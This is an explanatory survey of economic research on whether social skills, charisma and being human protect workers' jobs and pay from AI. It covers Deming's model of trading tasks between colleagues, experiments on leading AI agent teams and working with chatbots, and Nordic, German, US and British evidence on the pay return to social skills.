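# Soft skills, self-presentation and social identity as protection from AI in the labour market

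## The claim that people skills will protect workers from AI

Soft skills are abilities other than technical knowledge, such as communication, teamwork, persuasion and self-control. Employers have long valued them, but since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists and career advisers have recommended them for a new reason. They argue that if AI can do the technical part of many jobs cheaply, employers and clients will pay for the part that involves other people. Some also expect charm, good looks or loyal clients to count for more.

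Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made an early version of the argument in December 2022 in *Who gains and loses from the new AI?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He expected factual knowledge to become less valuable and persuasion more valuable, and described charisma and celebrity as "two traits that will rise in importance". He also thought the new tools would favour extroverts, whereas the previous generation of information technology had favoured introverts. By May 2026 he had added appearance. "Charisma will matter more. How you look will matter more," he said at an AI event in New York, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. Cowen does not expect mass unemployment, but he expects the losers to be people who are now successful. In an interview with the AI company Sana, *AI will change everything,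 just not all at once*, he pictured Manhattan consultants and law partners going from $2 million a year to $350,000 at an energy company in Houston.

Career advisers make a milder version of this claim. In June 2026 the Associated Press interviewed workplace experts for an article that ABC News carried as *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026). Maria Flynn, who runs the workforce nonprofit Jobs for the Future, said the skills that best resist AI are "the ones that are the most distinctly human", and named relationship building, conflict resolution, motivating others and ethical judgement. Colleen Adler of the consulting firm Gartner was more cautious, saying that AI's tone does not yet mimic human connection but "that could change".

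These forecasts rest on argument and experience rather than data on pay or jobs. They also mix abilities that researchers distinguish. Social skills, in the narrower sense, are the ability to understand, work with and influence other people. Economists use "noncognitive skills" for productive traits that ability tests miss, including perseverance, punctuality and warmth. *Hard Evidence on Soft Skills* (Heckman and Kautz, 2012) uses "soft skills" in much the same way, for the personality traits, goals, motivations and preferences that achievement tests do not capture. The Inter-American Dialogue (2016), a policy institute, lists several more near-synonyms, including "socio-emotional" and "character" skills, and adds that researchers tend to avoid "traits" because it suggests something a person cannot change. A conscientious loner may have strong noncognitive skills but poor social skills,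 so a study of one provides little evidence about the other. Looks are separate from both, since a person can have them without any skill.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study AI's effect on a worker by breaking the job into tasks. A bank teller's job has a technical part, counting cash and recording transactions, and a client-facing part, talking to customers and selling them loans or credit cards. A cash machine substitutes for the teller's technical work, because the more counting it does, the less the bank needs a person to count. It may also complement the teller's sales work, if cheaper counting makes selling worth more.

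*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) explains how automation can complement human skills with a model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a process where every step must work, improving one step helps more when the others are reliable. Suppose a financial adviser succeeds only if the analysis is right and the client accepts it, and the analysis is right half the time. Better persuasion that lifts acceptance from 60% to 80% then raises successes from 30 in a hundred to 40. If AI makes the analysis right every time, the same improvement in persuasion raises successes from 60 to 80, which is twice the gain.

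The effect is much weaker where software can stand in for the person. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, show the difference with a standard formula for an occupation that produces reports (Y) from technology (A) and human skill (H):

Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of technology, and ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually express that ease as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is low for complements and high for substitutes. Steele and Cruz start with ten units of each input, equally weighted, which produce ten reports. When AI doubles the effective technology, output rises to about 13.3 reports if σ is 0.5, and to about 14.8 if σ is 5.

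The firm benefits from more output in both cases, but the effect on the worker depends on σ. If each input earns what its last unit adds, the same formula implies that the human share of the proceeds rises from a half to two thirds when σ is 0.5 and falls to just over a third when σ is 5. Reports also get cheaper as they become plentiful, so the money value of an hour of human work rises only if demand responds strongly enough to the lower price. A 1% price cut must increase the number of reports sold by more than 0.5% when σ is 0.5, and by more than 5% when σ is 5, a response that is rare among products.

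Bank tellers are the standard example of people skills protecting workers from automation, but their later history is less hopeful. Autor, drawing on work by James Bessen, reports that cash machines in the United States quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, while teller employment edged up from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more of their time on "relationship banking". Teller employment has since fallen by nearly 30%, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 13% fall between 2025 and 2035. Fortune (2026) quotes the essayist David Oks's explanation: "It is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers." Cash machines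 took over a task inside the branch, but phones let customers stop visiting it, which leaves tellers with little opportunity to use their people skills.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks, so the cost of separating a job's tasks matters as much as what AI can do. In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and the worker is left with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the firm cannot reassign the tasks separately, so the worker stays and AI improves their performance. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, in its summary of a talk on this work, gives the example of radiologists, who besides reading scans talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. It says the specialty is hiring at record levels, a decade after Geoffrey Hinton predicted its decline.

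In *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling*, a review of Garicano, Li and Wu's book *Messy Jobs*, Petrilli (2026) says that tightly bundled jobs mostly have "lots of dealing with humans" in common. That is true of many of them, but contact with people cannot be what protects them. Call-centre staff talk to people all day, and Petrilli counts their jobs among the routine ones that firms have already moved abroad and can automate. Tightly bundled jobs are protected because they are hard to split up. This protection may not extend to less expert colleagues. In a theoretical paper, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

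### Four sources of protection

If the client-facing half of a job survives, there are four reasons why people skills, or just being a particular person, could be worth paying for.

One way people skills can protect workers is by raising a team's output. Someone who explains things clearly, notices confusion and settles quarrels can help a whole group produce more, which is a real gain for the employer. David Deming, whose work on this point is the best known, treats social skill as whatever makes it easier to divide tasks among colleagues. This protection weakens if AI becomes good at coordinating people or leaves fewer colleagues to coordinate.

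Being chosen for work is different from doing it well. An applicant who interviews well gets the job, and a consultant who presents well gets the contract, whether or not they do the work better than the runner-up would. Much of what Cowen says about looks and charisma concerns this advantage in being chosen. One candidate's gain is at least partly another's loss. If ten people apply for one job and all take a course in interviewing, nine still won't get it.

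Buyers may also prefer a human even where a machine would do equally well. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement the "relational sector". Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School told the Associated Press that a nurse's care during his hospital stay meant something to him that a robot's would not have. This kind of preference protects workers because they are human, even if they have no special charm, but the buyer must know who did the work. Cowen told Sana that he had moved two thirds of his effort from writing to podcasts, talks and mentoring, because "people don't want to hear an AI podcast", whereas readers cannot tell who wrote a text. He also expects readers to accept AI writing in time, so by his account the preference may not last.

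Clients' trust in a person they know is another form of protection. Iansiti gave the example of a salesperson whose clients have bought from the same person for ten years: "That has value and that's hard to transfer to artificial intelligence." That trust is also hard to transfer to another human, even a newcomer with better social skills, so it protects people who already have clients and can shut out people who are trying to find some.

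Real jobs call on people skills in more than one way. Cowen thinks lawyers will concentrate on getting and keeping clients. Getting clients depends on being chosen, and keeping them depends largely on trust. But each of these ways needs separate evidence. An experiment in which sociable people raise a team's output is not evidence about whether patients would accept a robot nurse.

### What "protected" can mean

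The experts the Associated Press interviewed focused mainly on whether workers keep their jobs, and Cowen mainly on who rises and who falls. Keeping their pay is a third outcome, and workers can have any one of the three without the others.

The clearest evidence that employment and pay can move in opposite directions comes from *Expertise*, in which Autor and Thompson (2025) studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks,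 and the remaining problem-solving required knowledge that fewer people had. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, and many more people could do the remaining counting and stocking. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that satellite navigation similarly replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which led to more drivers on lower pay.

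Only some people skills are scarce, which weakens the claim that they will protect workers from AI. Autor and Thompson, for example, use greeting customers as an example of a task that almost anyone can do. If AI takes over the expert part of a job and leaves pleasant conversation, the job may survive, and employment in it may even grow, but at lower pay. If AI leaves negotiation that few people can handle, pay may rise while the number of jobs falls.

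A scarce skill may not stay scarce, because high pay attracts more workers, which pushes pay back down. Economists call this a supply response. Autor cites an extreme case, a study by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti of American estate agents. When house prices rose, and commissions with them, so many people entered this client-facing trade that average earnings did not rise.

Doing better than other workers is easier than getting a secure job or a steady wage, but it may be worth less. If a programmer's pay fell from 100 to 70 and a more personable colleague's fell from 100 to 90, the colleague would be ahead of the programmer but still poorer than before. Higher productivity does not guarantee that a job survives, either. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) points out that AI can make each junior worker more productive and still reduce the number of juniors a firm wants.

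### Exposure scores and pay returns

Research on these questions often uses AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. The scores depend heavily on the method, and Steele and Cruz found marked disagreement when they compared six sets with their own. In one set, which Massenkoff and McCrory built from the use of Anthropic's Claude models in late 2025, a task scored 1 if users handed it over completely, 0.5 if they did it themselves with Claude's help, and 0 if hardly anyone used Claude for it. The average occupation scored 0.08 and the highest 0.73. These scores do not show who gains and who loses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that exposure measures do not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology or whether a worker will lose a job.

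The other number is the pay return to a skill, which is the percentage difference in pay that goes with one standard deviation more of the skill, between workers who are alike on other measured traits. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84% of people. If the pay return to social skill were 5% (an invented figure) and workers with average social skill earned $50,000, otherwise similar workers one standard deviation above average would earn about $52,500.

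An average worker who took a course and climbed to that level would not necessarily get the extra $2,500. That figure comes from comparing different people, and the more sociable ones may also have had better-connected parents, better health or better looks, which the researchers may not have measured. Well-paid jobs may themselves teach people to deal with clients. On the other hand, a crude questionnaire blurs real differences in skill, which usually makes the return look smaller than it is. Heckman and Kautz conclude that soft skills cause success rather than just accompany it, and that programmes can improve them. However, their conclusion covers a wide family of traits and does not show how much a course in charisma would raise a worker's pay.

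Even if better social skills do raise one person's pay or chance of being hired, the effect may not hold when everyone improves. If social skills make teams more productive, a whole workforce could in principle gain from improving them. But if they help because employers hire the most likeable candidate, training benefits one person only as long as the other candidates don't improve too.

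## How social skills raise pay in a team

David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2015) adapts the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's theory of trade to colleagues. Countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it makes relatively well, and colleagues can gain in the same way by concentrating on the tasks they do relatively well and swapping the results. They lose some of that gain when they misread a request, explain too little or do the same job twice. In Deming's model, socially skilled workers lose less of it.

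### Trading tasks

The model has two workers, and each of them needs a long list of tasks done to produce anything. What worker j achieves on task i is

y_j(i) = A_j α_j(i) l_j(i)

Here A is general ability, which Deming calls cognitive skill, α is how good the worker is at that particular task, and l is the time the worker spends on it. Final output is a geometric average across the tasks, so leaving any task undone reduces it to zero.

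Deming lines the tasks up from 0 to 1, beginning with those that most favour worker 1 and ending with those that most favour worker 2. At point i, the ratio of worker 1's productivity to worker 2's is

γ(i) = (A₁/A₂) exp(θ(1 − 2i))

θ (theta) measures how much the two workers' relative productivity varies across tasks. If θ is zero, the abler worker is better at every task by the same proportion, so the two have no reason to swap tasks. If they have equal general ability and θ is 1, worker 1 is about 2.7 times as productive as worker 2 at the first task, they are equally productive at the middle task, and worker 2 is about 2.7 times as productive as worker 1 at the last. With the same equal ability and θ at 0.5, the largest difference is only about 1.65 times.

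If these two workers could swap tasks without losing any work, each would do half the tasks for both of them. Deming gives each worker a social skill S between 0 and 1, and when one does a task for the other, only a fraction S* = S₁ × S₂ of the work arrives in usable form. He suggests reading S as the probability that a worker correctly tells a colleague what she is good at. This is a narrow idea of social skill. Talking produces nothing by itself in the model, so a person who needs more meetings to get the same amount done has less social skill.

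Because of the loss, workers keep some tasks that a colleague would do better. If the two are equally able, worker 1 hands over a task only when worker 2 is more than 1/S* times as productive at it. Worker 1 ends up doing all the tasks below a point iL for both of them, and worker 2 does all those above a point iH. In between is a band of tasks that each does alone, and its share of the total is

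iH − iL = −ln(S*)/θ

The logarithm of a fraction is negative, so the minus sign makes the share positive. Better social skills and a higher θ both shrink the band. If the formula gives 1 or more, the two workers are better off not cooperating.

### What teamwork is worth

For two equally able workers, the formulas in Deming's *Appendix materials* (2017) simplify to a short expression. Teamwork multiplies each worker's output by

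exp(θ(1 − iH)²), where iH = 1/2 − ln(S*)/(2θ)

In an invented example, θ is 1 and both workers have an S of 0.9, so S* is 0.81. They keep 21% of the tasks, iH is about 0.605, and output rises by a factor of exp(0.395²), or about 17%. Two workers with an S of 0.7 have an S* of 0.49, so each hands over a task only if the other is more than twice as good at it. They keep 71% of the tasks, and their output rises by about 2%.

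| Social skill of both workers | Gain if θ = 0.5 | Gain if θ = 1 | Gain if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 2% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 17% | 49% |
| 1 (nothing lost) | 13% | 28% | 65% |

The table shows a zero because, when θ is 0.5, neither worker is ever more than 1.65 times as good as the other. When S is 0.7, one would have to be just over twice as good for swapping to be worthwhile.

A worker's gain also depends on her colleague's social skill. At a θ of 1, a worker with an S of 0.9 gains about 7.5% when her partner has an S of 0.7, less than half of what she would gain with an equally skilled partner. Her partner also gains 7.5%, because the formula uses only the product of their skills and each worker's pay equals the value of her output. A worker's social skill therefore raises her colleague's pay as much as her own, so comparing individuals' pay can miss part of what social skill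 contributes.

Social skill is worth more money to a more able worker because 17% of a large output is more than 17% of a small one. It is also worth more when θ is high. Raising both workers' social skill from 0.7 to 0.9 increases output by 4% when θ is 0.5, 14% when θ is 1 and 21% when θ is 2.

### What AI could do to θ

The model in Deming's 2017 journal article does not include AI. Any conclusion about AI is therefore an inference, and the model could imply that AI raises or lowers the pay for social skills.

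AI that helps people most with what they do worst would lower θ. An engineer who writes badly might pass client reports to a colleague. With AI to draft them, she can do the reports herself. She may well be better off, because her weakest task has improved, but she has less need of a colleague and therefore of the skill to work with one. In the two-worker example, if θ fell from 1 to 0.5, the benefit of raising both workers' social skill from 0.7 to 0.9 would fall from 14% to 4%.

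AI could instead raise θ by taking over repetitive tasks and leaving people with a more varied and unpredictable mix. Deming interprets the effect of earlier computers in roughly this way. He takes θ to be the share of tasks with no single best method, and cites case studies in which firms that computerised moved skilled staff into flexible teams.

AI might also make swapping itself easier, for instance by turning one specialist's notes into something another can use. Everyone's S would then move towards 1. Teams would gain, but people who were already easy to work with would lose much of their advantage.

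There is little evidence on which of these effects is largest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that most studies of generative AI measure the productivity of individuals, although most people work with others. The review describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers, in which scientists who used AI published 67% more but AI research covered a narrower range of topics. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted work also cited each other 24% less often. This is consistent with people needing each other less, but citation patterns are only indirect evidence of how office workers divide tasks.

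### Jobs and pay in the United States

To see whether demand for social skills had grown, Deming used O*NET, a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers what their jobs require. His social-skill score for an occupation averages four items: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why). He split occupations at the median of this score and at the median of a similar score for mathematics.

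Between 1980 and 2012, jobs in the more social half of occupations grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of US employment. Jobs that also required a lot of mathematics accounted for 7.2 of those points. Mathematical but less social jobs, which include many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. A shortage of people with technical skills probably doesn't explain this decline, because it should have made pay in those jobs rise fast. Their pay rose by only about 5.9% after inflation over the 32 years, against about 26% in jobs that required both mathematics and social skill.

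These trends are consistent with the model but do not show that task trading caused them. Negotiation and persuasion make up half of the social-skill score, and people use both to win clients as well as to divide work with colleagues. Deming finds that offshoring, trade and the growth of services explain only part of the shift, and that social jobs still grew when he leaves out management, health care and education. In the appendix, after he adjusts for other features of the work, an occupation's social-skill score is still linked to its pay growth, but the link to its employment growth over the whole period becomes statistically unclear.

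Deming studied individuals using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a sample of Americans who were 14 to 22 in 1979. The survey didn't test social skill, so he built a score from four answers: how outgoing people said they were in 1981, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school, and whether they played school sports. Among people of the same age, sex and race in similar places, the pay return to this score was 10.7%. Part of that reflected general ability, and among people with the same result on the armed forces' aptitude test, the return was 5.5%, about a quarter of the return to the test result itself.

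The figure keeps falling as Deming adds controls, to 4.3% once he allows for self-esteem and people's sense of control over their lives, and to 2.9% once he also allows for years of education. None of these estimates is obviously the right one. If outgoing teenagers stay in education because they get on well with teachers and classmates, comparing people with equal schooling leaves out part of the benefit. But if well-off parents provide both the clubs and the degrees, even 2.9% may be too high.

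As the model implies, social skill paid more for people with higher aptitude test scores. Before the extra controls, the return was about 6.8% for someone one standard deviation above the average score and 3.0% for someone one standard deviation below it. Deming found no such pattern for noncognitive skill, which he measured by self-esteem and sense of control. However, the pattern for social skill appears only among people with at least some college education, so it offers little reassurance to less educated workers.

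The evidence for the role of θ is weaker. Deming could not measure θ, so he used routine work as a stand-in, reasoning that repetitive jobs have a low θ. More sociable people did tend to hold less routine jobs, and moving to such jobs was relatively better for them than for others. But the model also implies that workers in general should earn more after moving to less routine work, and in this survey they earned less. Moves into jobs with a higher social-skill score went with higher pay, and the gain was more than twice as large for workers one standard deviation above average in social skill as for average workers. The claim that social skill pays in social jobs therefore has reasonable support, but forecasts about AI that depend on θ rest more on theory than on data.

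### Has the return grown?

Deming also compared the 1979 group with a second survey, of people who were 12 to 16 in 1997. He looked at both groups at ages 25 to 33 (2004 to 2012 for the younger group). Among full-time workers, the pay return to social skill rose from 2.0% to 3.7%, while the return to aptitude scores fell from 20.3% to 15.1%. The link between social skill and having full-time work grew more. One standard deviation more social skill was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of working full-time in the older group and 3.0 points in the younger.

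The main difficulty is that the two surveys asked different questions. The later one has nothing on clubs or sports, so Deming compared the two ratings of outgoingness from the older survey with two items on extraversion from a personality questionnaire in the newer one. If the newer items capture social skill more accurately, the return would appear to rise even if employers' behaviour had not changed. In both surveys people rated themselves, and being outgoing is in any case not the ability that the model describes. A talkative person can be hard to work with. Such crude measures may understate the return in both periods, but that does not help much in judging the trend. (Swedish conscription records provide a better basis for that.)

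The estimated rise in the pay return is also imprecise. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the data are compatible with an increase anywhere from almost nothing to about three points. Deming also finds no clear sign in this comparison that social skill pays more for people with higher aptitude scores, although the model implies that it should. He attributes this to the narrower age range and the cruder measure of social skill, and the pattern in the older survey also weakens when he applies either limitation there. His explanation is plausible, but the comparison between generations still does not confirm this part of the model.

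The data end a decade before ChatGPT's release. Deming attributed the trend partly to computers being "still very poor at simulating human interaction", which is much less true of language models.

### Leading a team of AI agents

Pay data alone cannot show that socially skilled people make teams more productive, because employers may simply be promoting people they like. Experiments can separate the two explanations by assigning people to teams at random. In one such experiment, which Deming cites, Anita Woolley and colleagues found that groups performed better when their members scored higher on a test of reading emotions in people's eyes, even after accounting for the members' intelligence.

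*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) used random assignment to compare leading people with leading AI. Each of 249 participants led six teams of three people and six teams of three AI agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About half led the human teams first. The teams solved puzzles such as identifying a strange fish and the virus that had infected it. Every member held some clues that nobody else had. Followers could message only the leader, who had to draw out the information and decide how likely each of five answers was.

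Teams whose leaders were one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for teams whose leaders were one standard deviation below. Some of this gap came from what Weidmann and colleagues call hard skills, such as typing fast or being good at this sort of puzzle. After controlling for these skills, replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better still raised a team's score by about 0.55 standard deviations.

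Leaders who did well with human teams mostly did well with AI teams too. The correlation between a leader's results with people and with AI was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, or 0.69 after removing the effect of hard skills. Without a correction for noise in the scores, these figures are 0.67 and 0.52. Successful leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams and said "we" and "us" more often, but writing more words did not help.

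Emotion seems to have mattered less with AI. Leaders who used more positive language got better results from human teams, but the link was weak when the followers were AI agents. Skill at recognising emotions in faces also predicted success slightly less well with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the ability to find out what others know seems to help with AI teammates too, while a manager whose main strength is keeping people cheerful may add less to a team of AI agents.

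Weidmann and colleagues wanted a cheaper leadership test, not a forecast of the future of management. The AI version cost $23 a participant, against $114 for the human one. Each follower in their puzzles held private clues, so the leader needed the followers. In an office, a firm could give one AI agent all the documents, and a leader would have less information to draw out of the team. The AI followers also did not vary as people do, and the researchers did not check whether high scorers lead well in real jobs.

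### Working with a chatbot

Many more people work with a single chatbot than lead a team of agents. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Help from GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and help from Llama raised it by an estimated 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than people were.

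The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimate a correlation of 0.34 between the two abilities. However, three questions give limited evidence of how good someone is alone, and among participants who answered six the correlation was 0.64, so the two abilities may overlap more than the main figure suggests. AI also reduced the variance in ability by 59% and made an advantage in solo ability worth less than half as much. This narrowing is in general ability (A in Deming's model) and does not show that θ has fallen, because two people can become equally good overall and still have different strengths.

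To find out what made someone good at working with AI, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score each person's prompts for signs of perspective-taking, which here means keeping track of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher scores did better with AI, but the scores did not reliably predict how well they did alone. Each person also tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts showed more perspective-taking than usual. Solo ability did not predict the quality of the AI's replies.

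A clear and complete prompt gets a better reply whether or not its writer thought about the AI's point of view, so the link between perspective-taking and reply quality may not reflect the social skill that helps human teams. Riedl and Weidmann found that the link became stronger when they adjusted for prompt length and readability, but they accept that they cannot establish cause. Perspective-taking is also hard to recognise in a prompt, and individual human raters agreed poorly about which prompts showed it.

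Riedl and Weidmann expect better AI to make this skill more valuable. In their data, the skill helped more on questions the AI tended to get right, presumably because a good collaborator knows how to get the right answer from the AI and when to trust it. When GPT-4o's help made people do worse, its advice was usually correct. But there must be a limit, because anyone can copy the answers of a model they know is almost always right, and current models are much stronger than the two in the study. The skill is more likely to keep its value in open-ended work, where people have to explain what they want and judge whether they have got it, but the study did not test such work.

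For now, people seem to do most of the adapting when they work with AI. In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), a study based on interviews with 14 knowledge workers, people led the exchange and learned what the AI was good at, while the AI stayed passive and took account of their expertise only temporarily. In a human team, both sides usually keep track of who knows what. If only the person does so, that person's skill matters more, but an AI that remembered its users' strengths could do some of this tracking.

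Neither experiment measured pay, and Deming's model leaves open how it would change. In the model, each worker has limited time, so even a weaker colleague can usefully take over some tasks. A firm can run many copies of an AI model at once, so it has less reason to save the AI's time by giving work to a person. Someone who works well with AI may therefore produce more without earning more, especially if many others can do the same.

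## How the pay return to social skills has changed, and for whom

Sweden has better records for judging the trend than the United States, because its armed forces assessed almost every young man in the same way from 1969 to 2000. At 18 or 19, each man took a test of cognitive skill and had a 25-minute interview with a psychologist, who scored him from 1 to 9. High scores went to men who seemed mature, energetic, emotionally stable and able to take initiative. One stated aim of the interview was to identify men who could not function in a group.

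Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, matched these scores to wage records from 1992 to 2013. For each year, they compared men aged 38 to 42 who were the same age and had the same cognitive score. In the private sector, the pay return to the interview score rose from about 7% in 1992 to about 14% in 2013. The return to cognitive skill changed much less, and fell after 2000.

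Only about half of the variation in scores from a single interview seems to reflect real differences between men. Edin and colleagues scaled up the returns to allow for this noise, but they made the same correction in every year, so it cannot by itself explain the doubling.

Most of the rise came between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. A rougher estimate of the return in 1985 is close to 8%, about the same as in 1994. Expecting social skills to keep gaining value at the Swedish rate therefore means extrapolating from roughly a decade of fast change.

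### Who gained in Sweden

The return to noncognitive skill rose most among the best-paid men, from the 90th percentile upwards, and this made pay more unequal. Between 1995 and 2010, pay at the 90th percentile rose by nearly 10% relative to pay at the 10th. Edin and colleagues attribute 43% of that widening to the higher return. The figure is 60% for the gap between the top and the middle, and 25% for the gap between the middle and the bottom. The remaining 57% of the overall widening is the net effect of two opposing changes. The changing return to cognitive skill narrowed the gap, while changes unrelated to either skill would have widened it by more than it actually grew.

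About half of the rise came from differences between occupations. The return grew by 5.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2010, but by only 2.5 points among men in the same occupation. High scorers increasingly worked in jobs with abstract, non-routine tasks, and a man's chance of being a manager came to depend more on his interview score and less on his cognitive score. Differences between firms or industries explain less of the rise.

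Edin and colleagues conclude that the return to noncognitive skill rose relative to cognitive skill because employers wanted more of it, not because fewer workers had it. In the jobs where the relative return rose most, the workforce also shifted towards men who were strong in noncognitive skill. If scarcity had been the cause, employers would be expected to use less of the skill where it became most expensive. They also conclude that the inflow of these men was a supply response that limited the rise without cancelling it. Offshoring and investment in information technology seem to have added to demand, because the relative return rose more in the jobs and industries they affected most.

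### Being outgoing, diligent or nice

The Swedish interview score combines sociability with persistence and calm under stress, so researchers cannot tell from it which of these became more valuable. Finnish conscripts take a written personality test with 218 yes-or-no statements, such as "I easily make new friends". In *Evolving Returns to Personality*, Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) used the answers to measure extraversion (sociability and energy) separately from conscientiousness (dutifulness, deliberation and striving for achievement). They had scores for 79% of Finnish men born between 1962 and 1979 and compared these scores with the men's earnings at ages 36 to 39.

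Between 2001 and 2015, the return to extraversion rose from about 2.5% to 7.5%. The return to conscientiousness stayed at about 5%, and the return to cognitive skill fell by about 5 percentage points. Among men with the same years of schooling, conscientiousness had no return, while the return to extraversion reached about 9%, more than the return to cognitive skill. Conscientious boys did well at school, and their qualifications led to well-paid professions. Extraverts did worse at school but started work earlier, had fewer spells of unemployment and more often became managers.

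Much of the rise in the return to extraversion in Finland came from a stronger link between extraversion and steady employment. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted were 0.5 percentage points more likely to have a steady job in 2001, and 2.5 points more likely by 2015. The return also rose most near the bottom of the earnings distribution, from about 1% to 6% at the 20th percentile, compared with 3% to 5% at the median.

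Timing explains part of the apparent conflict with the Swedish result. Izadi and Tuhkuri point out that the Swedish gains came at the top of the pay distribution before 2001 and lower down afterwards, and their Finnish data begin in 2001. Even so, returns remained higher among well-paid men in Sweden, but not in Finland.

The countries also differ on whether social skill is worth more to people with high cognitive skill, as it is in Deming's model. In Finland, average earnings in 2015 were 33% higher than in 2001 among men in the top third for extraversion and the bottom third for cognitive skill, but 19% higher among men in the bottom third for both. Among men with high cognitive scores, earnings growth was almost the same for extraverts (22%) and introverts (23%). In Sweden, social skill was worth more to people with high cognitive skill, but this advantage was no larger in 2010 than in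 1995. The evidence from both countries therefore doesn't suggest that having both skills is becoming more valuable.

*Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts* (Navarini, 2026) also separates social skills from diligence, using German data. It used skill scores from questionnaires and tests taken at age 17 to estimate the return in hourly wages in a person's first job. The direct return to social skills, which holds education after 17 fixed, rose from 2.2% for Germans born in 1987–1995 to 8.7% for those born in 1996–2003. The total return, which also includes the effect of social skills on that education, rose from 3.0% to 7.3%. The direct return rose about as much for people with low cognitive skills as for people with high ones.

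The total pay return to diligence fell from 5.6% to 0.8%, mainly because being diligent as a teenager became less of an advantage in entering and completing higher education. Among people with low cognitive skills, the return fell by about 10 percentage points. Navarini's explanation is that diligent people tend to enter routine occupations, which have shrunk.

The German figures for social skills depend heavily on Navarini's model, which assumes that people belong to one of two hidden types that differ in unmeasured ability. Simpler regressions on the 2,219 people with recorded wages give a rise of 1 to 4 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Standard statistical criteria favoured three types, but Navarini chose two because the estimates were more stable, and reports that the main results hold under other assumptions. The German study makes the Finnish finding more believable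 but would be weak evidence on its own.

Being outgoing is also different from being nice. In the World Bank paper *Do Socio-Emotional Skills Pay Off and Can They Be Developed Through Training?*, Angel-Urdinola, Kugler and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier estimates for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. A difference of one standard deviation in a trait was associated with 1.4% to 3.1% higher pay. Lower agreeableness had the largest figure, and the researchers associate it with assertiveness and a willingness to challenge consensus. The averages cover many countries and don't show how these pay differences have changed over time. But they suggest that a worker who becomes more accommodating may be easier to work with without earning more.

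### Graduates and less educated workers

In the United States, the pay return to social skills seems to have risen mostly for college graduates. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, Kim and Kwon (2024) used the two surveys that Deming compared and split men aged 23 to 33 by education. Among college graduates, the return rose from 1.2% in the older generation to 7.5% in the younger. Among high-school graduates, it was about 2.4% in both generations. College graduates with strong social skills also moved increasingly into jobs that require those skills.

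The high-school estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be a rise of nearly 3 points, but that would still be well below the graduates' gain. The two surveys in Deming's comparison asked different questions, so Kim and Kwon also used a personality questionnaire that both generations had answered, and the result held. However, the older group answered it in 2014, when they were about 50 or older, and a successful career may itself make people more outgoing.

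British research is more encouraging for workers without degrees. *Social Skills and the Individual Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024) followed 39,442 people aged 19 to 39 whose education had ended at school level or below. Between 2003 and 2018, those in the third of jobs that most required social skills earned £13.30 an hour on average, compared with £8.86 in the third that least required them. Most of that gap reflects other differences, such as qualifications and full-time work. After allowing for these, pay in the more social jobs still grew faster, by an extra 0.4% to 0.5% for each year a worker stayed with the same employer, or roughly 2% after five years.

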